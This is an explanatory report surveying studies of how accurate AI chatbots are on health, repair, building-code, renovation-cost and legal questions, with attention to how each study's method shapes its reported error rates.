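In the NewsGuard audit, chatbots repeated 35% of the falsehoods about Taiwan but only 20% of those about the West, probably because few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news and state media fill the gap.

A published correction doesn't always fix chatbots' answers, particularly about pictures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about false claims and fake content. Two versions of Gemini treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, both before and after Full Fact published its article. Grok also continued to treat an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

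Evidence on whether chatbots improve what people believe is mixed. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while a chatbot was helping them. But *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found in an earlier randomized experiment that a model's fact-checks could make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

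Householders often ask about subjects that fact-checkers cover poorly. Professional fact-checkers examine health myths and political rumors, but hardly anyone publishes a formal correction of a bad tip about boiler additives or damp walls. Such a tip can spread through shops, forums and trade blogs for years, and a chatbot may repeat it without finding any source that contradicts it.

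## Health advice

Researchers and health services publish a great deal about medicine, and other experts review much of it, so models learn common medical facts well. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence, scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that this was the first perfect score on the test.

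The right health advice depends on the patient, but patients' questions, unlike exam questions, often leave out details needed to answer them. For example, iron tablets may help one tired person and harm another whose body already stores too much iron. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* points out that even general advice about diet can depend on which foods a country fortifies, on blood test results, and on pregnancy or existing illness.

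Guidelines also differ between countries and change over time. Britain's health service invites women to breast screening from about age 50. The main American advisory panel recommended routine screening from 50 until 2024, when it lowered the starting age to 40. An American page from before 2024 can therefore seem to confirm the British rule.

Sellers of false cures, such as unproven stem cell treatments and supplements, have the same financial reason to fill the web with praise for their products as the seller of a useless boiler additive.

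### How often advice could cause severe harm

NOHARM, a test of medical recommendations, measures harm directly. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026) describes 100 cases in ten specialties and ten slightly altered versions of each case. The cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists. The researchers changed details such as ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients.

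In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion, after giving her drugs to reduce any reaction. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in GPT-5.5's answer.

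To grade the answers, the researchers listed the actions, both sensible and harmful, that a doctor might consider in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving out the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did. A language model then compared each answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

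Following advice from 20 general models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, treatment or warning, rather than harmful recommendations.

For comparison, the researchers scored a response that recommended nothing. It carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. This implies that only those cases included an action that all three physicians considered severely harmful to leave out. If four-fifths of the weakest system's failures were omissions, it missed such an action in about 20 of every 37 such cases.

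These figures don't measure how often real patients are harmed. The researchers chose puzzling cases, and their grader was strict, often marking an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor who asked. On the other hand, doctors had written the questions, and the researchers added details where a case lacked them. A patient asking about the same problem would probably give the model less information.

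The researchers also ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each. They wrote better plans with help from GPT-5.4 than with an ordinary internet search and medical references, but they often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own answers. The lay participants in the Oxford trial also dropped correct suggestions, so medical training does not seem to prevent this.

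### Questions designed to mislead

Tiller and colleagues reached a much harsher verdict in a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They put 50 questions to each of five chatbots and judged half of the 250 answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They chose five subjects in which misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

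They also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that one question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The question implies that raw milk has benefits worth the risk of infection, so a chatbot that simply suggests an amount has made a mistake. Other questions were more neutral, such as whether hepatitis B vaccines are effective.

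Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment, or to harm from following it without professional guidance. One useless supplement in an otherwise sensible list could therefore make an answer problematic. The experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. They also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives an unscientific claim the same standing as a scientific one.

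The form of the question made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot can answer "Does eating sugar cause cancer?" with a no, but "Which supplements are best for overall health?" prompts it to name supplements.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. This may be because fact-checkers and health services have corrected more of the myths about vaccines and cancer, though the study did not test that explanation.

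The 50% figure can't serve as an error rate for current chatbots or for ordinary questions. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and the models were already old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists a 2022 version of ChatGPT, an August 2024 version of Grok, and December 2024 versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta AI. The researchers also acknowledge that their adversarial questions may have overstated the problem.

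Tests of newer chatbots on ordinary patient questions tend to show better results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity on 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but the reviewers judged none potentially harmful.

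Questions about head injuries carry more risk. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, experts rated most answers about concussion as safe but found 27 that could cause harm. Some of these delayed or weakened the advice to seek care, some approved a return to driving or sport too soon, and some were not cautious enough about children.

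### Tests in which AI outperforms doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before settling on one. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

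The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right. Access to reference materials therefore raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points.

The study did not include the specialists or whole teams who would normally handle such cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). It also reports that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A person using ChatGPT may therefore have a similar model, but without the structure that makes it gather evidence before it answers. The study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has started a study with real patients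 at a Boston hospital.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on conversations instead of diagnoses. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, which reward qualities such as accuracy, completeness and attention to context.

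The best score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page is 57.0, for a version of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. LLM Reference also lists two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.1 on the hardest conversations and, by July, 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a separate set based on clinicians' own requests. Physicians who wrote their own answers scored 43.7 on the professional set, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026). They had web access, unlimited time, and questions from their own specialties.

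These scores are points earned against the criteria, not percentages of correct answers, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean that a specialist gave bad advice more than half the time. OpenAI deliberately included many requests that its models had handled poorly, and in about a third of the examples physicians were trying to make the model fail. The comparison with physicians is also weakened because one of OpenAI's own models graded the answers, and because busy doctors may not write down everything that earns points on a long list of criteria.

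Chatbots can do better than experts on ordinary patient questions too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, reviewers rated 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. They rated 9.8% of the experts' answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with a calculated figure of about 2.7% for the chatbots. "Incorrect" included answers that lacked key information, so reviewers may have marked experts down for short answers.

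### Why the verdicts differ

The favorable and unfavorable results can all be true, because the studies measured different things.

| | Source of the questions | Information available | What graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* | Researchers, often with leading wording | A single question | Advice that could mislead a lay user | 49.6% of answers problematic |
| NOHARM | Doctors asking specialists | A written case with the relevant history | Harmful or missing actions | Possible severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
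| MAI-DxO | Published and hospital cases | Answers and test results on request | The correct diagnosis | 80% to 83% correct |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians | A conversation | Points on a list of criteria | 60.5, against 43.7 for physicians |

Suppose an answer should recommend ten actions but recommends only nine, and makes no false statements. A fact-checker would find no errors, and a grader who gave each action one point would award 90%. Under NOHARM's rules, the same answer would count as potentially causing severe harm if all three physicians had rated the missing action 9. In a test like MAI-DxO's, the missing action would not affect the score as long as the diagnosis was right.

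Access to information matters just as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which models were wrong about 80% of the time when they had only the sparse details available early in a case. They did well with fuller information. MAI-DxO could request blood test results that somebody typing at home can't provide.

The quality of health advice also depends on the model and the product. NOHARM found that clinical tools built around searching medical sources did better than general models, but Vishwanath and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, reported that general models outperformed specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Users therefore can't tell from a label such as "medical AI" which product gives better advice.

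Studies that start from patients' own requests are the closest to everyday use. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites one by Draelos and colleagues, who tested four older chatbots on requests for medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. Current models would probably do better. The gap between the two ranges shows how much a reported failure rate depends on the definition of failure.

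### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a hospital convinced that a neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide he had bought online. He became paranoid, hallucinated, and stayed in the hospital for three weeks.

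His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter. By comparison, *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* cites a trial in which healthy volunteers took bromide daily for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose reached 340 to 390 milligrams per liter, still below the toxic range.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not check what he asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether the replies included a warning. They could only estimate from the dates which version he had used. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

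Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar answer, it may have been true for a different use but lacked the warning he needed. He may also have ignored a warning, or drawn his own conclusion from a general answer about chemistry. The case shows one way a chatbot might contribute to a poisoning, but not how often that happens.

### Which health questions suit a chatbot

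Current chatbots seem to be good at answering general questions about well-studied conditions, such as what a diagnosis means, how a common operation works, what a vaccine protects against, or what a medicine is for. The results on weight-loss surgery and wrist injuries support this, although they cover only a small part of medicine. The answers to such questions are much the same for everyone, and many reliable pages give them.

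Questions about what a particular person should do are riskier. Whether a headache after a fall needs a scan depends on the person's age, medicines and other symptoms, and a clinician may need to test balance, eye movements and memory. Whether someone can stop a blood pressure tablet depends on why a doctor prescribed it and on recent readings. A chatbot can explain what these decisions depend on, but it can't examine the person. Its reassurance is a poor reason to wait if delay could be dangerous.

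Products and treatments that somebody profits from need extra caution. The *BMJ Open* results suggest asking whether a treatment works before asking which version is best. "Which supplement is best for knee pain?" encourages the chatbot to pick one, whereas "Does any supplement help with knee pain, and how good is the evidence?" allows it to answer that none helps much.

Omissions are harder to guard against than false statements, because a false statement gives the reader something to check. A patient can compare a wrong dose with the leaflet in the box, and a search for an invented disease may turn up the hoax. But a patient can notice a missing warning only if they already know that the answer should have included it. *First, do NOHARM* similarly points out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to someone who trusts it.

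*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that answers from Copilot and Gemini about cancer tablets were highly accurate but only moderately complete. A patient could check every sentence, find it correct, and still not learn that the tablets interact with another medicine.

Asking directly for the missing parts may help. In NOHARM, general models gave their best answers when the prompt asked them to be complete. A patient can ask what symptoms should prompt urgent care and which tests or follow-up a doctor would arrange. The patient can then compare the answer with the leaflet or a health service's page on the condition to see whether anything is missing.

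## Trades, repairs and building work

Models learn from medical textbooks and guidelines, which record much of what doctors know. Plumbers, electricians and phone technicians learn more of their work by watching others and handling equipment, so less of their knowledge appears in the text that developers collect. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which technicians relied more on rules of thumb and locally shared knowledge than on fixed manuals. A heating engineer, for example, may recognize a failing pump by a sound that a householder could hardly describe in a message.

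Manufacturers keep some written knowledge private. Models often gave generic or incomplete advice about iPhones whose Face ID had failed, for example after a battery replacement. Much of what a technician needs for that job is in Apple's own diagnostic software, calibration procedures and repair documents.

Forums fill part of the gap, but their advice often conflicts. The Reddit discussions that Rahman and colleagues collected mixed accurate advice with misleading and unsafe suggestions, and people argued over several causes of the same fault. Parts also differ between versions of a product, and rules, such as those on bathroom sockets, vary by place and year. Lightwave Learning's *NEC 2023 → 2026 Code Comparison*, a course for American electricians, has 51 lessons on the changes between two editions of the national code.

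A wrong answer can also cause permanent damage. A pierced phone battery can catch fire, and running a repair tool on a failing hard drive can destroy the only copy of someone's photographs.

### A car that would not start

A technician who isn't sure what is causing a fault can take measurements. The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* describes a couple whose Chevrolet Tahoe would not start the day after they replaced a sun visor. An AI chatbot told them that disturbing the wiring could stop the car's control modules from working. The husband disconnected the battery for a while to reset the modules, but this didn't help.

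The magazine's writer then asked Google's AI and ChatGPT about the same fault. Google's answer began with fuses and the module that controls locks and starting. ChatGPT listed a drained battery as a possible but unlikely cause. The writer would have checked the battery first, with an $8 meter, because the visor's only wiring is for a small light, and a light left on overnight can drain even a new battery. A reading below 12 volts would probably have explained the fault.

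The couple had not reported the real cause when the article appeared, so the chatbots may have been right. But the mention of the visor seems to have steered their answers towards the wiring, much as "maybe pulled it" steered other models' answers towards a strained muscle. One reader who asked the same question got a list that began with a run-down battery and gave the voltages to look for.

### Nearly a thousand repair questions

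Rahman and colleagues tested repair advice on a larger scale in June 2026. They took 991 questions from Reddit, of which 350 were about recovering lost data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Three technicians, each with over ten years' experience, wrote a solution to every question in their own field and could draw on the most popular Reddit comments. Three other experts checked the solutions and revised 31 of them.

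Six models then answered the questions in English and in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it safe or unsafe. It had the technician's solution only when grading correctness. The table gives average scores for the largest group of phone questions, the 63 about phones that would not start or kept restarting.

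| | Correctness, English | Correctness, Bangla | Completeness, English | Completeness, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A correctness score of 3 means that the answer was partly accurate but missed important technical points. Nearly all the completeness scores are higher, although missing steps lower both scores. This is probably because the grader noticed more gaps when it could compare the answer with a technician's. Someone reading a chatbot's repair advice at home has no technician's answer to compare it with.

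The safety results varied most. GPT-5.4's answers about computers were safe 88% of the time in English and 76% in Bangla. On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 25% in both languages. The researchers found that Claude 4.6's unsafe answers often gave too little warning about batteries, liquid damage or invasive steps. The instructions probably made this worse, because they required each model to answer in one concise paragraph and work with the information given, which left little room for warnings and discouraged questions.

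Rahman and colleagues also combined the four grades into an overall score:

overall = (correctness/5 + completeness/5 + practicality/5 + safety) ÷ 4,

where safety is 1 or 0. GPT-5.4 had the highest, 0.84 for data recovery in English. That does not mean it was right 84% of the time. An answer with the lowest grade for correctness, completeness and practicality would still score 0.4 if it was safe.

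The researchers read GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers to see what had gone wrong. In data recovery, the model sometimes recommended disk repair software before telling the user to copy the drive. It also suggested software for a physical fault. Its phone advice was weak on circuit board damage, and its computer advice often gave long lists of commands without putting the most likely next step first. It did better on clearly defined problems, such as encrypted drives, loose connectors and faults that someone could see or confirm with a basic electrical measurement.

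Answers in Bangla were generally less accurate and left out more diagnostic detail, though Qwen 3.6 did almost equally well in both languages. The questions were translations, so they may not match how Bangla speakers describe a broken phone. The grader may also be worse at judging Bangla, which would explain some of the gap.

Using a model as the judge made it possible to grade almost 12,000 answers. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased or miss technical details, and that human grading would be a further check. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, GPT-5.4. Models from one company tend to share errors, so the judge could have accepted some of GPT-5.4's mistakes. The test allowed only one reply per question, whereas a technician would ask for a photo or a reading and then think again.

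### Recognizing a fault from its description

Models do well when someone has already taken the measurements. In large buildings, sensors monitor the heating and cooling equipment, and software alerts a technician when a reading crosses a limit. The technician then decides what to inspect. In *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), researchers from IBM and elsewhere turned 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about that decision. More than half concern air handling units, which heat or cool air and blow it through a building.

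Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on 40 questions about equipment, sampled from a larger set. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 29 models, averaged 73.6% across the types of equipment in the full set. The leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right. But the sample was small, and the practitioners had to choose from written options without seeing the equipment, so the result doesn't show that a model would repair a chiller better than they would.

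Small changes to the questions lowered the models' scores considerably. With ten options instead of four, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 59.8%. When the researchers also reworded the questions and reordered the options, it was right on both versions only 48% of the time. Each extra calculation or comparison in a question cut the odds of a right answer by 47%. If a model has a 75% chance of being right (odds of 3 to 1), one more comparison would lower that to about 61%.

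The researchers also reversed the conditions, changing "above" to "below", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time. The eight models tested this way each chose "None of the above" for at most 24% of the questions. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand, which reduces the risk that an original answer was still correct. A stuck valve, for example, can make air too cold as well as too warm.

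De Silva and colleagues conclude that models recognize the general form of a rule more than they evaluate its conditions. A householder may therefore get the answer to a similar but more familiar problem. For example, a radiator cold at the top usually has air in it, while one cold at the bottom usually has sludge. A model that responded mainly to "partly cold radiator" would recommend letting air out in both cases.

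A photo can show details that a user can't describe. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6, on photos of welds. An expert had judged whether each weld was good enough for boats and recreational vehicles, for aircraft and for farm equipment. Both models did better on 58 photos from the web than on 95 new ones from workshops and training centers. The researchers suggest that the models had seen similar web images in training.

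The published scores imply that, for farm equipment, GPT-4o accepted 47 of the workshop welds, 29 of which the expert had rejected, and 28 of the web welds, only 4 of which the expert had rejected. Much of this difference arises because the expert accepted 71% of the web welds for farm use but only 27% of the workshop ones. GPT-4o's chance of rating a good weld above a bad one, which depends less on the share of good welds, was 0.69 on the web photos and 0.64 on the workshop photos. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model was mediocre on both. Newer models probably read photos better, but a photo of a weld's surface doesn't show a crack inside it.

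### Multiple-choice and open questions

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, tested models on the same questions, first with answer options and then without. For EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025), 94 experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which covered 35 topics, such as power plants and transmission equipment. The table uses slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). The scores give hard questions three times the weight of easy ones.

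| | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options and a model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, a model that knew a share *k* of the answers would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model scoring 88% would therefore know 84% of the answers, so guessing would add only 4 points, while the scores fell by 21 to 36. The rest of the drop is probably because recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. People with a broken boiler have no list of options to give the model, so the scores on open questions are closer to what they can expect.

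On the hardest open questions, GPT-5 got 63% right and the other models got 46% to 59%, according to *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025). EPRI's summary gives a range of 46% to 71% for the top models. These models are about a year old or more, but EPRI keeps adding newer ones, and EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* still lists open questions as harder. EPRI is also developing its own assistant and model for the industry, which it did not include in these results.

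### Tests on building rules

Independent tests of chatbots on household wiring and plumbing rules are hard to find. Sparky AI, which sells an assistant for electricians, reports that ChatGPT correctly answered about 40% of questions on the American electrical code and that its own product answered about 95%. The company ran the test itself and had an interest in the result, so these figures are weak evidence about either product.

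*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on Hong Kong's fire code, which covers topics including escape routes, fire barriers and sprinklers. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer reviewed them. Two of the four researchers work for the company AAL Innovation, but all the models they tested came from other developers.

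When the questions named Hong Kong, Grok-4 got 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, Gemini 3 about 89% and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. Architects and fire engineers then graded open-ended answers from four models, one of them run in two modes. Average accuracy scores ranged from about 57 to 65 out of 100.

Those averages include partial credit, so they don't show what share of the answers were correct. A fully accurate answer earned 100 points, one that omitted critical information 60, one with invented content 30, and one that misunderstood the rule 0. A model could average 65 by answering half the questions perfectly and inventing something in the other half. An architect who knows the code might catch the inventions, but a flat owner asking whether a door may open inwards would not. The researchers also left out 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts' ratings of the answers differed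 widely, so even professionals find some of these answers hard to judge.

### Instructions for work that needs a license

Correct instructions can still be an error if the reader is not legally allowed to follow them. A customer in Queensland, Australia, asked the online assistant of the hardware chain Bunnings how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The assistant gave six steps, according to Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025). Only a licensed electrician may do that job there.

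In Britain, by contrast, people are allowed to change their own plugs, and many websites explain how. The steps in the answer may have been correct for a reader there.

A householder in Queensland cannot tell from how hard a job seems whether it requires an electrical licence. The Queensland Government's *Don't do your own electrical work* classes replacing a plug, moving a socket or repairing a heater as electrical work, but not replacing the drive belt in a washing machine. Unlicensed electrical work carries a fine of up to 40,000 Australian dollars, or much more if it exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. An insurer may also refuse to pay for a fire that the work causes.

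Bunnings responded that it had strengthened its safeguards so that the assistant would refer questions about electrical, plumbing and other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. It also put a notice to that effect above the chat box. According to its current terms, the assistant's do-it-yourself guidance comes from Bunnings' main and Workshop websites and "does not constitute advice". A page on the Workshop site repeats the government's list, including the plug on an extension lead. If that page was already there when the customer asked, the assistant's answer left out a warning that Bunnings itself had published.

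### What a renovation should cost

People also ask chatbots whether a builder's quote is fair, which is hard to judge even after the work is finished. In *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, Toshikatsu Oga asked several models 40 Japanese questions about renovation prices, such as how much it should cost to paint the outside of a 100 m² house. GPT-5.5, with its default settings, gave at least two usable price figures in 39 of 40 answers. In the median answer, the largest figure was ten times the smallest. The median ratio was 5 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models.

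Oga calls this ratio the span:

span = largest price figure in the answer ÷ smallest price figure in the answer.

A wide span does not always mean a vague estimate. Suppose an answer puts the cost of painting a house at 1.2 to 1.8 million yen. Its span, the highest figure divided by the lowest, is 1.5. If the answer adds that disposing of the waste costs 50,000 yen, the span rises to 36, although the estimate is the same and the answer is more useful. An extra figure can widen the span but never narrow it, so longer answers tend to have wider spans. The widest span, 1,400, came from an answer that gave both a rate of 10,000 yen per square meter and a project total of 14 million yen. Oga points out that GPT-4o's lower median partly reflects a limit on the length of its answers.

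GPT-5.5 also gave different figures when asked the same question again. Oga asked 20 of the questions five times each, and the span changed between runs on 19 of them. This does not show how often the main estimate changed, because the span can also change when one answer gives the same total for a bathroom but adds the price of a tap.

The finding about overcharging doesn't depend on the span. None of the models' answers gave an amount above which a quote would be too high, though such a limit would be useful to someone who already has a quote. Oga's sample question is only about what the work should cost, so a chatbot might give a limit if the user asked for one.

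Oga develops and sells a cost calculator that could compete with chatbots for these questions. He discloses this, leaves the calculator out of the main comparison, and has published the questions, the models' answers and the scoring code. The calculator gave an overcharging limit for only 3 of the 40 questions. Oga did not compare any of the prices with what real jobs cost, so the study can't show whether the chatbots' estimates were right.

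A homeowner can ask a language model for a single total price for a job, specifying the town, size and material, and for a list of what the total includes. They can also ask what price would justify a second opinion. Itemized quotes from local firms are still a better guide to local prices than either answer.

### Signs of a careful answer

An answer about building rules should name the country or state and the edition of the code. Qiu and colleagues tested part of this by asking the multiple-choice questions with and without the words "Hong Kong". Naming the place raised the score in 12 of 14 comparisons, and the average gain across all 14 was about 2.5 points. The benefit may be larger for open questions, which have no answer options to hint at the right set of rules. The researchers did not test whether answers that name an edition are right more often. A model could name the current edition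 but give a distance taken from an older one.

A careful reply to a repair question includes a request for the model number or states which version it assumes. In the closest test of this, De Silva and colleagues found that removing a short description of the equipment from each question lowered three models' accuracy by 8.6% to 10.2%. This is a good reason to copy the details from the equipment's label into the question, even if the chatbot doesn't ask for them.

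It is also a good sign, in principle, if a chatbot asks for a measurement before it diagnoses a fault, because many faults produce the same symptoms. *ElecSafety* (2026), a test about small programmable circuit boards, treats "cannot determine" as the right judgment when a decisive condition is missing. But none of the studies described here tested whether chatbots that ask for a reading diagnose household faults more accurately. The reading must also be safe to take. Most people can check a car battery with a cheap meter, but they should not open a fuse box to answer a chatbot's question.

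Finally, the answer should include a point at which the user should stop and call a professional. A useful stopping point depends on something the user can observe: "If the breaker trips again with everything unplugged, leave it off and call an electrician." Rahman and colleagues found that some of GPT-5.4's weaker answers described hazardous battery work or technician-level repairs without a clear stopping point. They did not measure whether answers with a stopping point are more accurate. A general notice such as the one above Bunnings' chat box appears with every answer, so it can't help a customer tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

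## Why reliability differs between fields

A chatbot may explain a vaccine well but give bad advice about a failing hard drive, such as running repair software on it. Six features of a question help to explain the difference: how much good text exists on the subject, how fast the facts change, how much the rules vary by place, whether users can describe their situation, whether anyone gains from spreading a falsehood, and how quickly a mistake becomes obvious. Researchers have measured some of these effects separately but don't seem to have tested all six together. Law and personal finance are useful examples because chatbots make conspicuous mistakes in both, even though both fields produce a great deal of text.

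### Text about the particular fact

Language models can get American case citations wrong even though courts publish far more than plumbers do. The volume and page number in a citation are as arbitrary as a boiler's fault code, so a model can't work them out from general legal knowledge, and most cases are mentioned too rarely for it to learn them reliably.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the replies. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the volume and page led to a case with another name. The rate of invented citations was about 25% for early models, 1.23% for the best release of 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is now a year old. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has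 about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with 12% at the 2024 rate.

Obscurity alone doesn't explain these results. The early models mostly cited landmark cases, while the GPT-4o models of 2024 cited the least famous cases and still invented cases least often. But citation counts exist only for real cases, so they can't show how obscure a topic was when a model invented a case.

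A model can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this by giving models passages from American court opinions and asking them to choose from a list what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right option with a similar holding from another case, so that "none of these" became correct. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, and most were small, cheap models, so the strongest chatbots may do better. The result suggests why plenty of text on a subject can mislead a model, because a similar case is usually available when the right one is missing.

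Courts see both kinds of mistake. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods listed 912 decisions in November 2025 and 2,203 by October 2026. According to Demir, 933 of the later total involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people without lawyers. These counts can't give an error rate because nobody counts the filings in which AI got everything right. They also include only the people who were caught, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out.

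### Legal tools that search

Early chatbots without search often hallucinated when answering questions about case law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases that found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Legal publishers then added retrieval, and some advertised the resulting tools as free of hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI legal research tools at Stanford in *Hallucination-Free?*. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of their questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, while a third product gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The version published in 2025 reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. Those products have changed since, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises reading the study with caution in 2026.

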